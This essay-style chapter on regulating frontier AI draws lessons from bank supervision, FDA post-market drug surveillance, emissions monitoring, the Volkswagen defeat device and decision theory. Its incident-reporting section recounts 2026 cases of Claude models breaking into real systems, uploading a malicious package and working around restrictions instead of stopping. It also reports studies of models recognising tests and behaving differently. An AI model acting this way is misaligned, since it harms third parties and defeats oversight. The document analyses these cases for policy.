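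Even a good auditor has less power than an examiner, because an auditor can refuse to sign a report but an examiner's agency can order the company to stop. Auditors also answer the question their client hired them to answer. The accounting firm KPMG approved SVB's accounts on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. The accounts followed the rules, which allowed the bank to leave out its largest losses. Audits would therefore be most useful to a government that could read them in full and act on the findings.

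### Technoprudentialism

Banks lend across borders, so national supervisors coordinate. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international institutions and standard-setters. In 2023 Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a similar "Geotechnology Stability Board" for AI. They called the approach "technoprudential", after the "macroprudential" policies that protect the financial system as a whole. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines the aim as finding and reducing risks to global stability before they cause harm, without stifling innovation.

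Eurasia Group describes financial governance of this kind as operating "largely above normal politics" and hopes for the same in AI, which seems optimistic. The FSB cannot compel anyone. Its recommendations matter because its members have examiners and legal powers at home, and because their governments all lose from a banking panic. Few governments have comparable powers over AI developers, and some think they would gain from being ahead of the others. A technoprudential board could still share warnings and test methods, but it could not make up for a lack of national supervisors.

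In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers. He called the effect of frontier models on cyber risk the most immediate concern and urged governments to support the safe release of models as a priority (FSB, 2026). He asked financial firms to prepare to recover from attacks and to make sure that critical technology suppliers could withstand them. He also warned that investors' optimism about AI, combined with heavy borrowing, could make a fall in the markets worse. Bank supervisors can make banks prepare for cyberattacks, but most have no power over the developers whose models make those attacks easier.

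Supervisors also have to keep up with the companies they watch. In VoxEU's *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability*, the economist Jon Danielsson argues that authorities are at a considerable disadvantage because private firms have the expertise, more computing power and, increasingly, better data. He recommends that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them directly to the firms' systems. A supervisor could then query a bank's system to learn how it would respond to a sudden fall in prices, and combine the answers from many banks to see whether they would all sell at once. He also recommends lending facilities that open automatically, because a crisis driven by AI could move faster than a committee can respond. Bank runs can already be fast without much help from AI, as when SVB's depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

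An AI regulator would need similar tools to search millions of pages of a model's activity logs for signs of trouble. If it rented them from a developer it supervised, it would depend on that company to find problems, and the tools might miss the same faults that the developer's own monitors had missed. The regulator could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, giving human examiners a random sample of the logs, and planting known faults to measure how many each tool found.

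## Reports of harm and recalls after release

Examiners and auditors look for faults inside a company, but the people who use its products are the first to notice many faults. Drug regulators therefore depend on post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence of harm after a product is in use. Environmental regulators measure emissions from chimneys and exhaust pipes, partly because emissions may be much lower during an official test than on an ordinary day. A regulator of frontier models would also have reason to monitor them after release, because users may be the first to notice faults and models may behave better in official tests than in ordinary use.

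### From a doctor's suspicion to a new label

Suppose a patient develops liver failure six weeks after starting a new pill for high blood pressure. Her doctor can tell the FDA or the manufacturer, but American doctors generally don't have to. The federal rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, requires the manufacturer to report any event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it or lists only a milder form, so liver failure would be unexpected even if the label mentioned raised liver enzymes.

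The company must report the case whether or not it believes the pill was to blame, and the report is not an admission that it was. The company then has to investigate and send any new information within another 15 days. It must also have written procedures for finding cases, and must review medical journals, foreign reports and complaints from its own customers. If it fails to keep the required records and make these reports, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

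The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to cosmetics, in seven databases. It began moving them into a single Adverse Event Monitoring System on 11 March 2026, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency* (2026). The FDA announced that the new system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter.

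A report shows only that someone fell ill after taking a drug. The FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* describes how specialists remove duplicates, read the full account of each case and judge whether the drug was the cause. The drug is more likely to be the cause if the illness went away when the patient stopped taking it and came back when she started again. If the evidence is good enough, the agency can change the label, warn the public, order a new study, restrict how doctors prescribe the drug or, rarely, ask the company to withdraw it.

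Most investigations end with a label change. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 possible problems that the FDA identified from its reports between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, changing the label in 319 cases. For a smaller group from 2014 and 2015, the researchers looked for published studies that supported the FDA's decision. They found relevant studies on 57 resolved problems, but those studies supported the agency's action on only 17. Either the FDA had evidence it did not publish, or it was willing to change a label on weak evidence.

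Safety warnings and withdrawals can come years after a drug is approved. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), examined 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 130 later received an FDA safety warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons. A 2007 law gave the agency more power to order studies and monitor drugs after approval. Among drugs that received a warning or were withdrawn within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterwards. Across all the drugs, however, the researchers found no statistically significant change in timing.

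### A ratio that finds suspicious drugs

Nobody can spot every pattern in millions of reports by reading them. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) used the British equivalent of the FDA's database to develop a simple statistical aid, the proportional reporting ratio. It divides the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular injury by the same share for other drugs.

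Suppose the database holds 200 reports about the new pill, 20 of them liver injuries, and 10,000 reports about all other drugs, 100 of them liver injuries. The ratio is

(20 / 200) / (100 / 10,000) = 10% / 1% = 10

Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, and 4 is close to the usual 5% threshold. The pill's chi-squared is about 137, so chance is a very poor explanation.

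Applying these criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and another 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. Most of the signals were useless, but the method had reduced a huge database to a list that specialists could work through.

The calculation uses reports, not patients, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the pill makes liver injury ten times as likely. If doctors sent in another 1,800 reports of headaches from the same pill, liver injuries would make up 20 of its 2,000 reports, or 1%. The ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though the same 20 people had liver injuries.

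Most cases also never reach the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, 20 reports would mean about 333 injuries. The risk would be about 1 in 300 if 100,000 people took the pill, but about 1 in 30,000 if 10 million did, and a regulator could not tell which was true from the reports alone.

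### Searching health records

The share of cases that doctors report can also change suddenly. Dabigatran (Pradaxa), a blood thinner, went on sale in the United States in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, a much older drug. The FDA soon received many reports of bleeding. *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (Husten, 2013) reports that agency officials blamed "stimulated reporting", meaning that doctors were paying closer attention to a new drug. Bleeding on warfarin was familiar, so doctors had less reason to report it.

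To check, the officials used the pilot version of Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and other health records. Sentinel can count how many people took each drug and how many of them later had a serious bleed, so the FDA can calculate a rate, which it cannot do from voluntary reports. Insurers and health systems keep their data in a common format, run the FDA's programs on it and send back the results, so the agency does not need a central store of medical records. According to the Sentinel Initiative, new data are still being added to the records of 138.7 million people.

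The pilot study covered about 10,600 new users of dabigatran and found less bleeding than among new users of warfarin. The FDA (2014) then compared more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over, adjusting more carefully for differences between the two groups. Patients on dabigatran had 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and intestines than those on warfarin, but 66% less bleeding in the brain and 14% fewer deaths. The FDA left the label unchanged. The early reports had pointed to a real risk, but they did not show its size or the drug's benefits.

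Sentinel works best for investigating harms that someone already suspects. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how the FDA used it to examine 11 new signals in three years. One began with a published report of a baby who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking a beta-blocker. Sentinel helped the agency estimate how often this happened in children, and the FDA then added a warning to the labels. When the FDA used Sentinel to search for unknown harms in widely used new drugs, the search produced two alerts that prompted an investigation, and neither went beyond the first stage.

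### Vioxx on the market

The 2007 law that led to Sentinel was partly a response to Vioxx. The first strong evidence that the painkiller was dangerous had reached the FDA more than four years before Merck withdrew it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx. Among about 5,000 patients who took it in trials, the agency saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes |
| June 2000 | Merck submits VIGOR, a trial in which patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, another painkiller |
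| February 2001 | An FDA advisory committee discusses VIGOR |
| April 2002 | The FDA adds the results to the label |
| August 2004 | An FDA study of patient records links high doses to 3.7 times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death found with a competing drug |
| September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx |

Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, so patients taking it had unusually few heart attacks. VIGOR could not rule this out, because it had no group on a placebo. A trial meant to test whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps did have one. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (2005), reported 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 3,059 patient-years on Vioxx, against 26 in 3,327 patient-years on placebo. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.) The rates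 per 100 patient-years were

46 / 3,059 × 100 = 1.50 and 26 / 3,327 × 100 = 0.78

so the risk was 1.92 times as high. The difference amounts to about 7,200 extra events for every million people who take the drug for a year.

A trial can reveal a harm that common without being huge, but it needs the right comparison and enough time. Doctors' reports could not supply that comparison, and the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months.

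David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who worked on the study of patient records, harshly criticized his own agency before the Senate. Graham (2004) estimated in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. His superior disputed the figures at the hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Graham also testified that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that the 2002 label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

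Graham blamed the agency's structure. He said the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later and was reluctant to admit a mistake, while the office that monitored safety had no power of its own. Graham was a party to the dispute, but the 22 months between the submission of the VIGOR results and the new label do not depend on his account. An AI regulator would have the same reason to defend its approval of a model, so the officials who approved it should not be the only ones with the power to withdraw it.

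### Meters in chimneys and a public list

Environmental agencies rely less on victims to notice harm. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required large coal-fired power plants to install meters that continuously record sulphur dioxide and other gases. The plants send hourly figures to the EPA every quarter and regularly check the meters against a reference method.

The rules also cover meters that stop working. If the meter has been reliable and the gap is short, the operator fills in the average of the readings before and after. If the meter is often out of service, the operator must use the highest recent reading, and eventually the most that the plant could emit. Each ton of sulphur dioxide uses up an allowance worth money, so a plant can end up paying more with a broken meter than with a working one.

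The Toxics Release Inventory relies on publicity. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, and requiring the EPA to publish the figures. The inventory doesn't limit releases, but *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that publicly traded companies named in the first published figures lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half over the next decade.

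Some of that fall may not be real, since factories are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the inventory with the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measurements. Publishing the figures puts pressure on companies to reduce them, and the cheapest way to do that may be to estimate lower releases.

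### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed official laboratory tests for years before outside researchers measured their emissions in traffic. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. The council expected the results to show Europe that diesels could be clean under strict American limits.

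For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues connected portable measuring equipment to the exhaust pipes of two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove the cars around California. They also drove one of the Volkswagens, a Passat, to Seattle and back. They reported that the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and that the other Volkswagen, a Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment and the roads were probably not the cause of the Volkswagens' high readings. Both Volkswagens met the limit in a California government laboratory.

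Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test. In these tests, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel hardly moves, and the driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The software checked the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on if the pattern matched a test. On the road it turned them down, which saved fuel and reduced wear on the parts.

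For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed the high emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 American cars for a software update that was supposed to lower emissions. California's regulators tested updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. They and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained why, and in September 2015 it admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of the cost of buying back cars.

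The road tests provided the evidence, but the company confessed only when regulators withheld approval for its next products. The European Union began requiring road tests of new models that year.

### What an AI developer must report

California and New York have each passed a law that gives AI companies a duty to report, like the one drug companies have. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

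| | FDA rule for drugs | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious and unexpected event | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Penalty for not reporting | Possible loss of approval | A fine of up to $1 million | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |

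The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. California's law covers four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

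Under the first of these, if a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report anything until someone got hurt. The FDA's rule also requires an injury or a medical danger, but one person becoming seriously ill after taking a drug is enough to trigger it, even if no one has shown that the drug caused the illness.

Several incidents in 2026 fell outside California's definition. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had discounted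 evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

On 9 October, Anthropic added in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of the detectives' time. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and *Fortune* and *The Business Times* covered the case.

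A 15-day or 72-hour deadline would probably not have shortened that delay. The false tip injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic, so it does not fit any of the four categories. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the break-ins do not fit any of them either. Anthropic published these cases without a clear legal duty, and a less open developer could have kept them secret.

A company can also avoid a deadline that runs from discovery by not looking for cases, which is why the drug rule requires written procedures for finding them. An AI law could require developers to search their agents' activity logs at set intervals, and the deadline could run from when the log recorded the event. The law could also adapt the power plant rule for missing data. If a developer had no usable logs for a week of an agent's work, the regulator would count that week as one with an incident.

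A broader definition would bring in many more reports, most of them trivial. Drug regulators handle this by having companies report serious and unexpected events at once and the rest in batches, which the FDA receives every quarter for three years after approval and then every year. An AI regulator could treat a break-in to an outside system as urgent even if nobody was hurt, and let developers report a model that ignored a website's rules in the quarterly batch. An official who saw 40 similar minor cases from three developers might recognise a pattern that no single developer could see.

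Publishing reports could put pressure on developers, as the Toxics Release Inventory did on polluters. California's law keeps the reports confidential and provides for an anonymised yearly summary. This protects details that attackers could use, but it also prevents customers from comparing developers. Any published counts by company would need adjusting for how much monitoring each company did, because the developer that monitored most carefully would otherwise appear the most dangerous. Differences in reporting put dabigatran at a similar disadvantage in comparisons with warfarin.

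### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers designed its software to behave differently in a laboratory, but AI models can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluations or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (now several generations old), scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

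Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) gives some reason to think that recognizing a test can change what a model does. The model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that belief, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Good test results may therefore partly reflect the model's guess about what the testers want to see.

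The 2026 break-ins show that the error can also be in the opposite direction. Volkswagen's cars polluted less in the test than on the road, while Claude did real damage because it treated the real world as a test. In both cases the test result poorly predicted what would happen elsewhere, and a regulator could not have corrected for this without knowing the direction of the error.

Monitoring in real use avoids much of the problem, because real requests contain none of the clues that give an artificial scenario away. The developer of a hosted model also knows how many requests the model answered, whereas the FDA receives reports without knowing how many patients took the drug. Suppose a developer draws a random sample of a million conversations and finds 50 in which the model seriously broke its rules, a rate of 1 in 20,000. If the rate in tests before release had been 1 in 400,000, the rate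 in use would be 20 times as high, and that gap would itself be a finding, as it was for the Passat.

The regulator could obtain such figures without collecting everyone's conversations. As with Sentinel, it could send the same search program to every developer, and each would run it on its own logs and return only the counts. But AI developers would have more of a stake in the results than the insurers in Sentinel do, because they would be searching for faults in their own products. So the regulator would need to check some of the results itself, and users would need to know that officials might read a small sample of their conversations.

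Independent AI researchers have less access to what they test than the West Virginia team did. Anyone could rent a Passat and measure its exhaust without Volkswagen's knowledge. A researcher can buy access to a hosted model, but sees only its answers to their own questions, and the developer can tell which account sent the questions. Only the developer or an official with legal access could run a comparable test on models that the company uses internally.

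Random sampling also misses rare harms, as trials do, and finds other harms only after they have happened. It is much better suited to finding faults that recur across millions of conversations than to detecting a single attack with a biological weapon.

### Switching off a model

When monitoring reveals a serious fault in a model that its developer hosts, the developer can recall it faster than a drug company could replace every pill in the country. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained almost immediately, and within about four days the company had begun restoring the previous version. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its testers had felt something was off, but that the numerical results had looked good.

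The developer of a hosted model can also take smaller steps than a full recall, such as blocking one kind of request, disconnecting the model from the web, or limiting access to customers with verified identities. These steps correspond to the FDA's restrictions on prescribing, except that the developer can enforce them automatically. A new warning on a drug label works only if doctors read it and act on it, and the warning for high-dose Vioxx did not work.

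Even a hosted model is harder to withdraw when customers depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Patients taking Vioxx could switch to other painkillers. Before ordering a recall, an AI regulator would need to know whether hospitals and other customers that depend on the model could switch as easily. Keeping the last sound version ready to run would be an inexpensive precaution.

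A developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies of its weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its language model, to approved researchers only. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or links, but people had already downloaded the files and kept sharing them. A developer can announce that a published model is dangerous, and large websites can stop offering it, but people who want it for a dangerous purpose have the least reason to delete their copies.

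Reports of harm from such a model still help the people who have to defend against it. If a published model proved good at attacking a particular kind of hospital software, the regulator could warn the hospitals and press the software's maker to fix it. Someone would have to notice the attacks first, though, because no one receives logs from a model running on a private computer.

A developer planning to publish a model's weights could host the model first and release the weights only after a period of monitored use. During that period it could still correct or withdraw the model. The right length for the period is hard to choose. OpenAI's users noticed the flattery within days, but the harm from Vioxx took 18 months to appear in a trial, and few developers would hold back a model for that long. Hosting would also reveal little about the versions people make after publication by removing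 the safeguards.

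## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Every regulator risks allowing something harmful or blocking something useful. With a given amount of evidence, it can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A developer faces the same tradeoff when it decides how long to monitor a hosted model before publishing the weights. If it monitors the model too briefly, it may release a dangerous model that it can't recall, and if it takes too long, people go without a useful one.

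People also notice some regulatory errors more than others. Patients injured by an approved drug can complain and sue, but those who die waiting for a good drug to be approved usually never hear of it. Drug officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to block too much. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had a reason to intervene too little, because a mistaken intervention would have been more visible than a mistaken delay.

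### A threshold for acceptable risk

Suppose a product brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is harmful, and blocking it brings neither. If p is the probability that it is harmful, releasing it is better on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which rearranges to

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Henry and Ottaviani's break-even point for drugs states the same rule in terms of how confident a regulator must be that a drug is good, which here is 99%. The rule compares averages, so a society that especially dreads disasters should set the loss, L, higher than the direct damage, which lowers the threshold.

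### The value of waiting

The threshold rule allows only two choices, now or never, but a regulator can often wait for better evidence. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion if safe and cost $990 billion if harmful, and the probability of harm is 0.5%. That is below the 1% threshold, and releasing the model now is worth on average

0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 990 = $5.0 billion

Now suppose a three-month test would catch 90% of harmful models and never raise a false alarm. The delay would use up $1 billion of a safe model's benefit. Waiting for the result is worth

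0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 0.1 × 990 = $8.5 billion

Waiting is better by about $3.5 billion, even though the model already meets the threshold. Economists call this gain option value, because waiting keeps open a choice that release would close. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wild land that nobody could later restore.

If d is the share of harmful models that the test catches and c is the cost of delaying a safe one, waiting pays when

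p × d × L > (1 − p) × c

A test that cannot distinguish safe models from harmful ones has a d of zero, so waiting for it only costs money. Waiting is also less worthwhile when the developer can undo most of the harm. If a recall would limit the loss to $20 billion, releasing the model at once would be worth $9.9 billion and waiting would be worth $8.9 billion. Delay can also do permanent harm, as it does to a dying patient who needs the drug this year.

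### Error rates fixed in advance

Drug regulators decide beforehand how often a trial may mislead them, and seldom estimate the probability that a particular drug is bad. According to the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the chance that a useless drug passes an ordinary trial is almost always at most 2.5%. By convention, a drug that works as well as its maker hopes has an 80% or 90% chance of passing, so it has a 10% or 20% chance of failing.

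Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that trial designers took these figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing. A factory that rejects a sound component loses the price of that component, but patients may die if a regulator rejects a sound cancer drug.

Regulators can calculate the effect of a looser approval standard. Suppose a trial passes 2.5% of useless drugs and 80% of good ones. If the regulator loosened the standard so that the same trial passed 25% of useless drugs, it would also pass about 98% of good ones. Out of 100 good drugs and 100 useless ones, the regulator would approve 18 more good drugs and about 22 more useless ones. The looser standard would do less harm overall if missing a good drug is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as approving a useless one.

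Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best error rate for 25 of the deadliest diseases. They used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake, then found the trial design with the lowest expected harm. The paper's "costs" are consequences for patients' health, not necessarily money. They include harm to the trial's participants, at least half of whom receive an ineffective treatment if the drug is useless. The figures for cirrhosis and hypertensive heart disease below come from the 2015 version.

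| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% |

The usual 2.5% threshold is therefore about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, and somewhat too loose for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo call criticism of the FDA that ignores the burden of disease "uninformed and vacuous". One can also use their method in reverse, to infer from an existing standard how heavily the agency weighs each error.

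The calculation leaves out how companies would respond. If a useless drug had a 25% chance of approval and approval were worth $200 million, a $50 million trial would break even on average, so companies would have reason to test many more drugs that don't work. Patients, companies and officials also disagree about how harmful it is to approve a useless drug compared with rejecting an effective one, and the best error rate depends on that comparison.

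The FDA has begun to consider this approach. Its draft guidance of January 2026 would let some trials use a success criterion that minimises the expected loss from both errors, given how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. The draft is not binding and covers only trials that use Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence.

The guidance also distinguishes the chance that a useless drug passes, which is the 2.5% error rate, from the chance that a drug that passed is useless. If only 10 of 100 tested drugs work, 8 of those 10 and about 2 of the 90 useless ones will pass, so roughly a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. An AI regulator that knew a test's error rate would still need some idea of how common dangerous models were before it could say how far to trust a pass.

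### Makena and approval on early evidence

In 1992, under pressure from patients, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company may sell such a drug once a trial shows an effect, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients do better, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

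Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. In a trial published in 2003, 36.3% of women on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. They had not shown that fewer babies died or fell ill, and had not designed the trial to find out. On 3 February 2011 the FDA approved Makena on condition that its maker complete a second trial.

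That trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. It found no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on the babies' health. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, sets out what followed:

- On 5 October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw approval, and nine days later the company asked for a hearing.
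- On 18 August 2021 the FDA granted the hearing, and the two sides spent the next year disputing documents and procedure.
- From 17 to 19 October 2022 the agency held the hearing. Its advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena worked.

The company argued that the second trial had recruited mostly outside the United States and from women at lower risk. FDA staff looked for any group of women in that trial who had benefited and found none. The FDA (2023) withdrew its approval of Makena and of eight applications for generic versions on 6 April 2023. This was twelve years after it first approved the drug and two and a half years after its own drug centre proposed withdrawal.

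Approving Makena in 2011 was a defensible bet on the evidence of the time. The problem was reversing the approval after the bet had failed. Deciding early is justified because the decision can be reversed, so a power to withdraw approval is worth much less if it takes 30 months to use than if it takes a week. RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* notes that the agency has largely relied on companies to withdraw such drugs voluntarily.

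Cancer drugs, which often use this route, have a similar record. By August 2025, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 accelerated approvals for cancer. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 23 of these were based on trials without a comparison group, and that they had lasted five years on average and up to ten. Of 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had missed their deadline.

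A long delay in confirming a drug's benefit can be a sign that the drug is weak or unsafe. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 approvals that the FDA later made permanent, and found that drugs with low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer to confirm. A company that fears a bad result has a reason to go slowly, though a small benefit also takes longer to detect. Still, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* credits the programme with bringing in treatments that are now essential, such as pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma.

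In December 2022 Congress changed the withdrawal procedure, too late for Makena, and allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA now asks for one trial by default, but Prasad and Makary say it may still ask for a second when the first measured only a short-term or surrogate outcome, an exception that suits accelerated approval cases.

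### Smaller doses of an uncertain medicine

A central bank usually has to decide how far to move an interest rate, rather than make a yes-or-no decision, and it does not know exactly what the move will do. In *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967), William Brainard worked out how that uncertainty should affect the size of the move.

Suppose the bank wants to lower inflation by g points. Each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by b points on average, with a standard deviation of s. If the bank raises the rate by x, the expected square of its miss is

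(g − bx)² + s²x²

The first term is the part of the gap that the bank expects to leave open. The second is the extra unpredictability that the bank creates by using its tool, and it grows with the square of the dose. The total is smallest when

x = (g / b) × 1 / (1 + (s / b)²)

Suppose inflation is 2 points too high, b is 0.5 and s is 0.25. A bank that was sure of the effect would raise the rate by 2 / 0.5 = 4 points. Brainard's bank would raise it by 4 / 1.25 = 3.2 points and expect 0.4 points of excess inflation to remain. If s were 0.5, it would raise the rate by only 2 points.

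The result applies to uncertainty about what a policy tool will do. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* contrasts it with an older principle that a policymaker can ignore uncertainty about outside disturbances. An oil shock may hit the economy whatever the central bank does, so the possibility of one is no reason for the bank to act less forcefully.

In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (2018), Powell, then chair of the Fed, compared Brainard's advice to starting with a smaller dose of an unfamiliar medicine. He added two cases in which doing too little does more harm than doing too much. The first is the threat of a severe event, such as a financial crisis, and the second is a drift in the public's expectations of inflation, which a weak first response can make worse. The Fed's unusually large rate rise of June 2022, after a survey showed signs of such a drift,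 fits the second case. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) reports a finding by the economists Alexei Onatski and James Stock that a central bank should also act more aggressively if its policy might have almost no effect.

Waiting has worked for the Fed when mistakes would have done little harm. In mid-1996 unemployment was lower than most officials thought the economy could sustain, and many of them wanted to raise rates before inflation appeared. Alan Greenspan, then chairman, suspected that productivity was improving and, in Powell's account, repeatedly persuaded the committee to wait one more meeting. It raised rates once in more than two years, and inflation fell from 1.8% to 1.3%. The public still expected low inflation, so the Fed could have caught up a few weeks later if Greenspan had been wrong.

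### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental law has a rule for acting on incomplete evidence, the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government that follows this form can still weigh costs and decide to do nothing.

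The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 held that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Taken literally, that rule would stop nearly everything new. Most actual rules fall between the strong and weak forms. For example, European chemicals law requires safety data before sale, and toxicologists divide a dose by factors of ten to allow for what they do not know.

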